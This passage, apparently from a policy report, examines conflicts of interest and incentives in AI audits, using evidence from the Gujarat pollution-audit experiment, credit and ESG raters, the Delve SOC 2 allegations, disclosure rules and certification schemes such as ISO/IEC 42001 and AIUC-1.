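| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

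Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. The arrival of more honest firms in the experiment therefore does not fully explain the improvement. The result is also evidence against the strongest form of Bazerman's argument, because the same firms reported more truthfully under different incentives.

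About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

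The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

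### Which parts of the reform deserve the credit

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They have some evidence on two of the parts. Auditors' reported pollution levels in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing and something else could have changed at the same time.

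The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant outside the reform became more accurate at other such plants, presumably because they realised someone might check those too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

They have no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment, the two parts that most directly address client payment. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. If auditors were assigned but paid too little, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. If they were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money and change nothing. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show how much good a central fund would do by itself.

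The researchers estimate the reform's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300. They stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions, particularly about the harm that the pollution did.

A test in an AI audit should be easier to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke, if the developer keeps the audited version. But a particulate reading has a legal limit and an agreed unit, while an AI auditor can report every number correctly and still choose a lenient scope. A back-check would therefore have to cover the choice of scope as well as the arithmetic. Gujarat's regulator could also disconnect a plant's electricity, but many AI audit reports go only to the client, so a more truthful report might have no effect on anyone else.

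### Credit raters and ESG raters

Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap was larger when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method could explain a constant gap, but less easily one that widens with the amount of business at stake.

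Griffin and Tang (2011) found a similar pattern inside a single agency. One team won business and issued ratings for CDOs (securities built from bundles of debt), and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had staff who could produce better ratings than the ones it sold.

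ESG raters mostly sell to investors, so they don't have the same direct conflict. They can still have commercial reasons to please a company. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating New Waters*, summarise three studies that found such effects:

- Li and colleagues (2024) studied two ESG raters, Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM, after Moody's and S&P bought them. The raters' scores became biased in favour of companies that were paying clients of the new owners.
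- Tang and colleagues (2022) found that companies got better ratings from a rater with the same parent company, although their later ESG performance was worse.
- Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that MSCI gave inflated ratings to companies in its own ESG indexes, on which investment funds are based.

These studies are relevant to any AI assessor that belongs to a larger corporate group. A company may pay nothing for its safety rating but spend millions on cloud computing or consulting from the assessor's parent company.

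Guo and colleagues themselves found the opposite when they examined Deloitte's ESG ratings in China for 2020 to 2022. Deloitte was the only accountancy firm they knew of that sold such ratings. It didn't give its audit clients higher scores than it gave companies audited by the other three large accountancy firms, or higher scores than other ESG raters gave those clients.

Deloitte's ratings of its own audit clients also predicted later scandals, accidents and violations better than other raters' scores for the same companies. Deloitte had no such advantage for companies it didn't audit. The difference was greatest in industries where Deloitte had more expertise and for companies on which other raters disagreed. Guo and colleagues conclude that auditors learn useful things about a company from visits and internal files.

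In 2024 the EU barred ESG raters from also carrying out statutory audits of accounts, on the theory that they might favour their clients. Given their finding, Guo and colleagues say this concern may be unwarranted. But their evidence covers one firm over three years, and the investors who used Deloitte's ratings paid for them. The evidence shows that a commercial tie doesn't always inflate a rating, but it doesn't show what would happen if the rated companies paid Deloitte for the ratings too.

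Other raters seem to have suspected bias anyway. They tended to upgrade companies that Deloitte had rated highly, but discounted its high ratings of its own clients. A conflict of interest can therefore reduce the value of an honest assessor's work, because outsiders can't tell that the assessor is honest.

### The Delve allegations

A 2026 dispute over SOC 2 reports involved a third party with an interest in the result, the company that sells the audit software. Delve, an American start-up, sells a platform that companies use to collect evidence for audits of their data security. An outside accountant is supposed to test the evidence and sign the report. Many AI audits also involve a client, a tool vendor and an auditor.

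In March, DeepDelver (2026), writing anonymously as an employee of one of Delve's customers, accused the company of "fake compliance" in the article *Delve*. The article alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms signed the reports without checking them. It also alleges that customers could adopt ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. More than 99% of customers in the previous six months had allegedly used one of two audit firms. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

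Delve denies wrongdoing. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blames a coordinated cyberattack by someone who became a customer under false pretences. He says that the posts mix fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and that every compliance platform uses templates. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve also said that it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors were responsible for the final reports. Kaushik repeated the denial in a video on 3 April, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

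Kaushik says that the attacker took Delve's own audit-tracking spreadsheet, so the company doesn't dispute that the leaked one was real. He also apologised for falling short of the company's standards. Delve said that it was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free new audits. These steps are consistent with the allegations, but an innocent company might also take them to keep its customers. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its programme, which Delve's co-founder described as "parting ways".

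Near-identical reports don't prove fraud either. Auditors often use standard wording, and two similar companies could properly get similar reports. Identical tests, sample sizes and risks for hundreds of different businesses would be much harder to explain. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has told the accountants who inspect one another's firms that SOC 2 work with such features doesn't meet its professional standards. Inspectors who see warning signs should typically compare about five of a firm's audits instead of reading just one, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The institute planned closer monitoring from June 2026.

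That guidance doesn't name Delve, and neither does *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a Journal of Accountancy interview with AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki. She describes vendors "allegedly promising clean opinions" and drafting standard reports for accountants who did no work on them, but stresses that most firms do the job properly. According to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, the AICPA promised in a separate notice about a compliance vendor to act against members if it found they had broken professional standards or lacked a licence.

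Probo, a competing compliance vendor, complained in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), published the day after the accusations, that no SOC 2 audit firm had faced meaningful discipline. WeMoral mentions a class action. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* reports that law firms were investigating a data breach at the AI recruiting company Mercor, and links the breach to Delve. A breach doesn't prove that an earlier audit was false, since hackers also get into well-audited companies. None of these accounts reports that a court, a regulator or the AICPA has found the allegations against Delve to be true.

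If these claims are true, the auditors' incentives were worse than in an ordinary client-pays audit. Suppose a platform sends an audit firm 200 clients a year at £5,000 each. A single adverse report might put £1 million of work at risk instead of £5,000. If the firm had a 40% chance of losing the platform's business over an adverse report, and faced a £2 million penalty if caught wrongly issuing a clean one, the chance of detection would have to exceed 20% to deter it, even counting only one year's fees. The AICPA has warned its members about contracts that make them financially dependent on a tool provider or let the provider control their judgment. AI auditors who get their clients through a software platform would face the same risk.

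A low price can also be a warning, as it was in Gujarat. DeepDelver says that Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, certification to a second standard and 200 hours of security testing. Even if the other two services were free, $6,000 would pay only $30 an hour for the testing. DeepDelver also admits that the customer's staff adopted security policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them. If so, buyers who wanted to finish quickly contributed to the problem. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications could themselves be liable.

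### Changing who pays and who chooses

The least disruptive reform would make it harder for clients to shop for a favorable result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay up front, so an agency's income depended less on whether the company liked the rating. An AI auditor could likewise require full payment before starting and list in its report every other auditor that had given the client a preliminary view. This would cost little, but the auditor would still have an incentive to please a client whose fees it hopes to earn next year, and the client could leave informal conversations off the list.

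The Tech Policy Press contributor and the Federation of American Scientists have proposed different forms of a common fund, which would mean clients no longer paid auditors directly. The fund's staff would have to set fees, which would be difficult because one AI audit may take an afternoon and another several months. A flat fee that suits the first would cover only a fraction of the second. If contributions were voluntary, a large developer could threaten to leave after a bad report. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether industry would accept a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

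Having a third party assign auditors would prevent developers from shopping for them, and it makes most sense together with a common fund. The main drawback is that each new auditor has to learn an unfamiliar system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where this takes a lot of work, as it would with an advanced AI model. Developers already hesitate to show their models and documents to auditors they have chosen, and would worry more about an assigned auditor that also worked for a competitor. Only a handful of firms may be able to audit the most advanced models, which would leave few to choose from at random.

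Assigning auditors also requires a legal duty to have an audit, because a developer that buys audits voluntarily can stop buying them if it doesn't like the auditor. Even in Gujarat, where plants that failed to submit an audit could lose their water and electricity, around 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year.

Mandatory rotation reduces the future fees at stake, as the 2% in the table of thresholds illustrates. It costs less than a common fund, but each change of auditor loses the departing auditor's knowledge of the client. An auditor who must give up one client also still needs others, and a reputation for leniency may attract them. Gujarat had a three-year limit throughout the experiment, and auditors chosen by the plants still filed many false reports. In the United States, three former chairmen of the securities regulator supported compulsory rotation for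 company auditors, but Congress didn't include it in its 2002 reforms.

A ban on advising audit clients would keep an auditor from having to check its own advice or risk a large consulting contract over a small audit. Deloitte's experience in China suggests that auditors may lose some useful knowledge as a result. Small AI audit firms might also struggle to survive on audits alone. A narrower ban would let a firm advise some companies and audit others, with a gap of perhaps two years before it could switch roles with the same company. The ban would need to cover payments from tool vendors and parent companies, or the conflict would move there, but it would not cover the ordinary audit fee.

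Evaluators that take no money from developers avoid most of these problems, but someone else has to fund them. Donors can have their own interests in AI companies, and a government may cut a budget for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The evaluators also still need the model, the staff who understand it and the computing power to test it, and a developer can withhold any of these. Independent funding therefore works best with a legal right of access, or at least a contract that prevents the developer from ending access because of a finding.

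Insurers have a different incentive, because a lenient audit can cost them money. If an insurer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor's most valuable customer would want to hear about faults. The insured company would ultimately pay through its premium. This arrangement is stronger than offering a discount to any company that shows a certificate, because the discount would give companies a new reason to look for an easy audit. The Partnership on AI's "incentive flywheel" therefore depends on insurers being able to tell good assurance from bad.

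An insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it covers, though. If a policy pays at most £5 million and a faulty system does £50 million of damage, the insurer doesn't bear the other £45 million. Nor does it bear harms that lead to no claim, as when a rejected job applicant never learns that the software was biased. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that demands a strict audit may lose business to one that doesn't. Insurers are better placed to improve audits of common, measurable failures than audits of rare disasters.

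Back-checks can be added to any of these arrangements, including the present one in which the client pays. If an independent body repeats one AI audit in five and recognises a lenient report half the time, the chance of detection is 10%, just enough to offset the auditor's gain in the original example. If better records and a preserved copy of the model let the body recognise 80% of the lenient reports it checks, the chance rises to 16%. That would make honesty more profitable in the original example, but not for the auditor that also hopes to sell £1 million of advice.

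## Whether publishing methods makes audits comparable

Nobody can repeat an audit without knowing how the auditor did it, and buyers need much the same information to compare two audits. Vendors have good reasons to keep some of it private. Regulators weighed those reasons in the market for ESG ratings, where they mostly required raters to disclose their methods but left them free to choose the methods.

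### Four kinds of secret

| What the vendor keeps secret | Example from a hiring audit | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The pairs of CVs that the auditor submitted | Other auditors, who can't repeat the test or spot bad questions |
| Scoring rules and thresholds | Whether an impact ratio of 0.78 is a pass | Buyers who are comparing two reports |
| Evidence the auditor saw | Whether the client handed over all its records or a selection | Insurers and regulators, who can't tell a sound system from a hidden fault |
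| What the audit left out | That nobody tested for age bias | The people the software judges |

Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they discovered that only one clearly did. If the requests had been secret, the flawed ones would still be lowering models' scores.

An unpublished cutoff can mislead a buyer even if the test questions are good. Wan and colleagues got very different attack success rates from one automated judge by changing its cutoff. If two vendors used that judge on the same chatbot with different cutoffs, a buyer who didn't know this would think one vendor had tested a much safer product.

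Secrecy about what an audit didn't test is the hardest kind to defend, because disclosing that the auditor didn't test for age bias, for example, gives competitors nothing to copy. The client may still object, because its customers might ask why the test wasn't done.

### The case for secrecy

An audit firm may spend a year writing and checking 1,000 test questions that a rival could copy in a minute. If the firm can't earn back the cost, it has less reason to write the next set. Audit evidence may also include the client's training data, customer records and unfixed faults. A list of prompts that made a chatbot explain how to build a weapon would help attackers as much as other auditors.

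Published tests also lose value once developers can train on them. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of a vendor's 1,000 questions, and the vendor publishes a random half of the questions. After the developer trains the chatbot on those 500, its failure rate falls to 1% on the published half but only to 9% on the hidden half. Anyone who repeats the published test will conclude that the chatbot has become ten times safer, although it is hardly safer for a user who asks a new question.

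Something similar may have happened with ESG ratings. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) studied monthly data from the rater Sustainalytics for 2009 to 2019. When Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month. The improvements look cosmetic, because they didn't predict fewer damaging news stories over the following year, and there was little evidence that they predicted changes in how companies handled toxic chemicals. The effect was strongest for criteria about preparedness, many of which a company can meet by writing a policy.

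Even if Sustainalytics changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the weight, that wouldn't explain why scores tended to rise. Cornaggia and Cornaggia think companies influenced their scores when the rater sent them draft reports for comment. If so, the study supports secrecy less than it first seems to, because hiding the criteria from the public does little good if the rated company is already discussing them with the rater.

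### The case for disclosure

Secrecy benefits a vendor with a bad method at least as much as one with a good method, while publishing lets a careful auditor show clients what the extra hours are for. Developers also need to know the scoring rules, because a company that fails a test can't contest the result or fix the fault without knowing what counted as a failure.

Secrecy has also made it harder to find out why raters disagree. Berg and colleagues had to estimate the ESG raters' formulas by regression because they couldn't look them all up. In research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 48% of users of ESG ratings had concerns about transparency in areas such as methods and data sources, according to ESG Today's *FCA Releases New Proposed Rules to Regulate ESG Ratings Providers*.

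Publishing methods can explain why two audits differ, but it doesn't necessarily make them comparable. In the earlier example of one hiring system with two correct results, a buyer could learn from the published methods that one tool counted all applicants and the other counted only the qualified ones. But if two products were audited with different tools, one with each of these, the buyer still couldn't tell which product was fairer. The buyer would need the same measure for both products, or the counts of applicants and selections to calculate it from. Publishing the counts may therefore help more than publishing detailed methods, though an auditor would have to merge or omit very small groups to protect people's privacy.

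### What regulators require of ESG raters

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued ten recommendations on ESG ratings and data in 2021 and a set of good practices in 2022. It asks raters to use "transparent and defined methodologies" and to make public disclosure a priority, but it doesn't tell them which methods to use. Its recommendations aren't binding, though several voluntary codes follow them. Pfaff and Utermarck, who work for the International Capital Market Association, report that 42 providers have signed the association's code but only 23 have filed a statement on how they apply it. They say that voluntary codes have materially improved transparency, but this isn't a neutral judgement because their employer publishes one of those codes.

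The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied since 2 July 2026. It gives different readers different amounts of detail:

- **The public** gets an overview of the method, the data sources, the topics covered, the main limitations and the conflicts of interest. The rater must say whether it assesses a company's financial risks, its effects on the world or both. If the rater combines environmental, social and governance scores, it must publish the weight of each. It must also disclose any use of AI.
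- **Customers and rated companies** also get the main indicators, a more detailed account of data and estimates, and the reasons when a change of method raises or lowers a rating.
- **The regulator**, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), can demand whatever it needs to supervise raters. Raters must keep records for five years in a form that makes it possible to replicate each rating.

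The law doesn't require raters to disclose trade secrets or use particular methods, but their methods must be "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification". According to its preamble, a diversity of methods is good for users and for competition. Rated companies may correct factual errors but may not influence the method or the result.

These disclosures are most precise about weights, but differences in weights explained little of the disagreement that Berg and colleagues measured. Differences in measurement explained far more. Neither list of disclosures expressly includes the formula that turns an indicator such as staff turnover into a score, and a rater could try to withhold that formula as a trade secret.

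It is too early to know whether the EU law has improved ratings. Raters already in the market had until early November to apply for authorisation and may keep operating until ESMA decides. The European Commission must evaluate the law by January 2029. The detailed rules became somewhat lighter before the law took effect. ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) removed or clarified elements that could be considered "unduly onerous or ambiguous".

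Britain is about two years behind. The FCA published its final rules, *PS26/22*, in November 2026. ESG raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. The draft rules required raters to publicly disclose their methods, data sources, use of AI and major changes of method, according to Manifest's *FCA sustainability disclosure*. *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the final rules regulate how raters produce and communicate ratings but don't prescribe a method or a view of sustainability.

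India has gone furthest towards regulating the content of ratings. Its 2023 rules require raters to publish their methods and to reflect matters specific to the Indian market in the way the securities regulator specifies. Pfaff and Utermarck report that several global raters left India or restructured what they sold there. Rules on content probably contributed, but they can't explain every such decision, because the costs of the EU law, such as having to open a local office, have also led some raters to reconsider where they operate.

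Investors don't expect ESG raters to agree just because they disclose their methods. In Sustainable Investor's *Users Embrace Divergence, but Trust Lacking in ESG Ratings*, Seb Beloe of the investment manager Foresight calls transparency about methods valuable "only up to a point", because it can't close the gap between what ratings measure and how companies perform.

A legislature that copied the EU law for AI audits would exempt much of the market. The law exempts ratings that one customer orders for its own use and that aren't meant for publication or distribution. It also exempts ratings made only for certification. Many AI audits are private reports to the client or lead to a certificate.

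### When more information brought more disagreement

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (2019), Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi tested whether ESG raters agree more about companies that disclose more. They used MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics ratings of 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. They put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each company's ratings in a given year, which averaged 12.3 points. They used Bloomberg's disclosure scores to measure how much ESG information each company had published.

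The raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. For the same company over time, a disclosure score one standard deviation higher went with 1.4 points more disagreement, or about 11% of the average. Disagreement also rose after countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory. This helps rule out that companies disclosed more because raters already disagreed about them, although most of the evidence came from relatively few countries. The version that *The Accounting Review* published in 2022 has the same main result.

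The software company Workday, for example, lengthened its sustainability report from 54 pages to 98. Its environmental rating then rose at Thomson Reuters, fell at MSCI and stayed the same at Sustainalytics.

Christensen and colleagues suggest that raters agree about companies that don't disclose information because the raters fill the gaps with similar rules of thumb. If a company doesn't publish its injury rate, and most of its industry does, every rater may assume the worst. Once the company publishes the figure, each rater has to decide whether it is good or bad. In a later summary of the research, they add that raters disagreed less about a company's efforts, such as having a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the share of women it employs.

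In credit ratings, by contrast, better disclosure tends to reduce disagreement. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to a shared understanding of what figures such as debt mean for a company's ability to repay. They similarly argue that governance disclosures had little effect on disagreement because decades of debate have given investors a shared understanding of good governance. This second explanation is less convincing, because Berg and colleagues found that raters agreed least about governance.

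The study is about disclosure by the rated companies, so it doesn't test what happens when raters publish their methods. But it suggests that giving AI auditors more evidence could make them disagree more. Two auditors who know only that a developer has a policy on bias may both give it full marks. If the developer then shows them an impact ratio of 0.95 for one job and 0.78 for another, they may disagree about whether the product is fair. They would still know more about the product than before, so their disagreement wouldn't be a reason to withhold the figures. Christensen and colleagues conclude that raters need to agree on what to measure, and on what counts as good, before disclosure can bring their ratings closer together.

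### Public rules and hidden questions

An AI auditor can publish the scoring rules and keep the test questions secret, as examiners publish a syllabus and a pass mark but not the questions. The vendor could replace a quarter of the questions each year and publish the retired ones, so that outsiders could judge their quality after a delay. The remaining questions would link one year's results to the next. Using both published and hidden questions can also reveal that a developer has trained on the published ones. In the earlier example, failure rates of 1% on the published half and 9% on the hidden half would be a strong sign of this, because the vendor had split the questions at random.

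An auditor who keeps the questions hidden can cheat, for instance by dropping the ones a client failed. To prevent this, the auditor can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file of questions and publish it before the audit. Any later change to the file would almost certainly change the hash, but nobody could work out the questions from the hash if the auditor had added some random text to the file before calculating it.

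Keeping the questions from the developer is harder. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question the auditor asks. The contract could forbid this, but an auditor who doubts the developer will comply should use the most important questions only once.

The EU's rule on records suggests a second arrangement for material that nobody can safely publish. An AI auditor could keep a sealed file containing the questions, the system's answers, the scoring software and its settings, and every draft of the report. A supervisor, or another auditor bound by confidentiality, could then check a sample of the work, though buyers would benefit only if such checks took place. Saving the answers is particularly important because the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. The checker could still rescore the saved answers, but couldn't ask new questions.

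### A standard summary

Buyers could compare audits more easily if every auditor also published a one-page summary with the same headings. The example below summarizes an invented audit of the recruitment software with different results for warehouse and engineering jobs.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | CV-ranking software, version 4.2, tested in March |
| Question and pass mark | Does the software select men and women at similar rates? Impact ratio of at least 0.8 in every job |
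| Scope | Warehouse and engineering jobs at one employer |
| Left out | Age, ethnicity and disability; whether the selected applicants were the best qualified. The client chose not to pay for these tests |
| Access | Records of 600 decisions, supplied by the client. The auditor couldn't check for missing records and didn't see the model's code |
| Method | Selection rates for each sex, calculated separately for each job |
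| Results | Warehouse: 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, ratio 1.00, pass. Engineering: 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, ratio 0.50, fail |
| Conflicts | The client paid £40,000 for the audit and £15,000 for staff training last year. After seeing a draft, it asked the auditor to pool the jobs. The auditor refused |
| Limits | With so few engineering applicants, the true gap in selection rates could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. The finding lapses when the software changes |
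| Sealed file | The auditor will keep the records and drafts for five years |

If a rival auditor pooled the jobs and reported a pass, a reader could use these counts to reproduce the rival's ratio and see that both auditors had the same data. The reader couldn't calculate selection rates for qualified applicants, but would know that nobody had tried to. The summary doesn't reveal how the software works, though the client would probably prefer to keep the entry on conflicts private.

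An auditor who had skipped most of the work could still fill in every row, so the summary helps readers compare honest audits but doesn't prove that an audit was honest. Summaries can also mislead if clients decide which ones to publish. If ten companies had audits and the four that failed did not publish theirs, readers would see only six passes. Medical researchers have had the same problem with unpublished drug trials, and many now have to register a trial before it starts. If AI auditors had to register each audit before starting it, readers could at least see how many summaries were never published.

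## Whether standards and accreditation produce rigour or box-ticking

A standard could specify what auditors test and require them all to publish the same kind of summary. Companies can already buy certificates for several AI standards. Some standards cover only how a company manages its AI, while others include tests of what the AI does.

### From standard to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, appeared in late 2023. A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, whose auditors read its documents, interview its staff and look for departures from the standard. Once the company has dealt with any serious departures, it gets a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a shorter audit each year. An accreditation body such as UKAS checks the certifier, partly by watching its auditors at work.

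In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. Its requirements cover impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' competence, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The British Standards Institution (BSI) promotes it as a way to ensure that companies can rely on auditors with standardised skills.

Sensiba, an American certifier, reports that the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Until ISO/IEC 42006 came out, accreditation bodies had to rely on general rules for certifiers of management systems.

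Companies pay their certifiers, and certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, so the client-pays model applies at both levels. Certifiers may also be able to choose their accreditation body. BSI, for example, advertises accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people, make named staff responsible, keep records and correct failures. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio.

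The developer of the hiring software in the earlier examples could therefore get a certificate without fixing the software. Its staff might find that women applying for engineering jobs are half as likely as men to be selected, an impact ratio of 0.5, record this as a risk, and note that a manager has accepted the risk until there is better data from more applicants. A strict auditor might question that decision, but the company would have followed a documented process.

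The certificate does show that an outsider found a working system for noticing and handling problems. A developer without such a system might never have calculated the ratio for engineering. If a rejected applicant sued, the records would also show who knew about the gap and when. But the certificate applies to the organisation, or whichever part the company put forward, and stays valid when the company replaces a model. A customer can't learn from it how often a particular model makes mistakes.

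### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the position of an auditor at Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to do these audits:

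1. The client chooses which agents to certify, typically starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the client's policies and safeguards with the standard, then helps it fix any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats, for example by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months but lapses unless the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds the certificate. Frequent retesting matters because vendors often change their agents. A harmful change made on a random day would go untested for an average of six months under yearly tests, but only about six weeks under quarterly ones.

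Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls on safety and society. He also notes that the standard does not define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose how much of a product to submit, including which tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

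AIUC has a financial interest in almost every step. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. International rules, by contrast, bar certifiers of management systems from consulting for the companies they certify. Schellman does the final audit separately, which helps, but by then AIUC has tested safeguards it helped the client build. Schellman's chief executive, Desai, has warned against this kind of conflict of interest.

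AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money on bad agents. Whether they would depends on who pays the claims. If an agent's faults caused insured losses averaging $50,000 a year on an annual premium of $30,000, an insurer that paid all the claims would lose $20,000 a year, while a company that took a 10% commission and paid none of them would earn $3,000. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commissions and doesn't carry the full risk. If so, the founders' argument is weaker, although AIUC could still lose its reputation and its insurance partners after a series of large claims.

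Outside contributors help AIUC write the standard. They include people from Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit. The alliance also contributes, and now lets certified companies display AIUC's mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. Companies that hold the certificate can help to shape the standard too. When KPMG became the first of the four largest accountancy firms to get an AI agent certified, for an agent that interviews its staff to collect their expertise, it announced that it would join AIUC's consortium. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't eliminate risk.

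On 19 October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still being piloted, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The magazine's November podcast describes the certification as "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1".

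The partnership could reduce AIUC's control over its own auditors, because accountants need a licence and other accountants inspect their firms. But the AICPA would be adding AIUC-1 to SOC 2 reports, which already have problems. In April 2026, soon after the accusations against Delve, the Journal of Accountancy acknowledged that technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports had raised doubts about the reports' credibility. The AICPA has since proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria. If accountants sign an AI certificate without examining AIUC's tests, their licences will make the certificate more prestigious but add little scrutiny.

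### Evaluators' conditions and Singapore's tests

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on ownership and payment concern the evaluator's independence, not the developer's product. Evaluation organisations wrote them and would gain from wider access to developers' models. An organisation could meet every condition and still run a weak test, though this would be easier to spot if developers used several evaluators, as the forum wants.

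Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and free software toolkit, in 2022. A company answers questions about its processes under 11 principles, and the software tests its model for fairness, robustness and explainability. The company normally runs the tests itself, and AI Verify sets no pass mark. The resulting report gives a customer measurements to examine but no outside assurance that the company chose suitable test data.

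In 2023 Singapore's government handed AI Verify to a foundation whose leading members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. The UK government notes that in February 2025 the foundation began a pilot that paired assurance providers with organisations using generative AI. It involved 16 testing firms and 17 deployers. Testing firms stood to gain customers from the pilot, which also showed how much work a realistic test takes. One of its main lessons was that testers shouldn't expect ready-made test data to suit a particular application. Testing a hospital's summarising tool, for instance, requires medical records and a doctor's view of which omissions matter.

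| Scheme | Who wrote it | Who gains | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of national standards bodies | Certifiers, consultants, publishers of standards | The company's processes |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with a consortium | AIUC and its accredited auditors | One agent's behaviour, and the processes around it |
| AI Evaluator Forum conditions | Evaluation organisations | Evaluators seeking access | The evaluator's independence |
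| AI Verify | Singapore's government, later an industry-backed foundation | Testing firms, companies wanting a free tool | Processes and some outcomes, usually by self-test |

### The route Britain chose

British officials compared three ways to improve AI assurance before publishing their September 2025 roadmap.

The AI audit profession could certify individual auditors, as other professions do. A qualification would help buyers recognise competent auditors and give newcomers a career path. But it requires courses and exams that mostly don't exist yet, and the boundaries of the profession are unclear because its work overlaps with data science, cybersecurity and privacy.

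Certification could instead cover processes, such as a firm's method for a bias audit. Two firms with the same certificate should then do similar work. The UK government worried that a certificate might imply agreement on best practice where none exists, and discourage firms from updating their methods. It also cited experience with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The cost put many firms off, and approval took six months to a year on average, in which time an AI developer might release several new versions.

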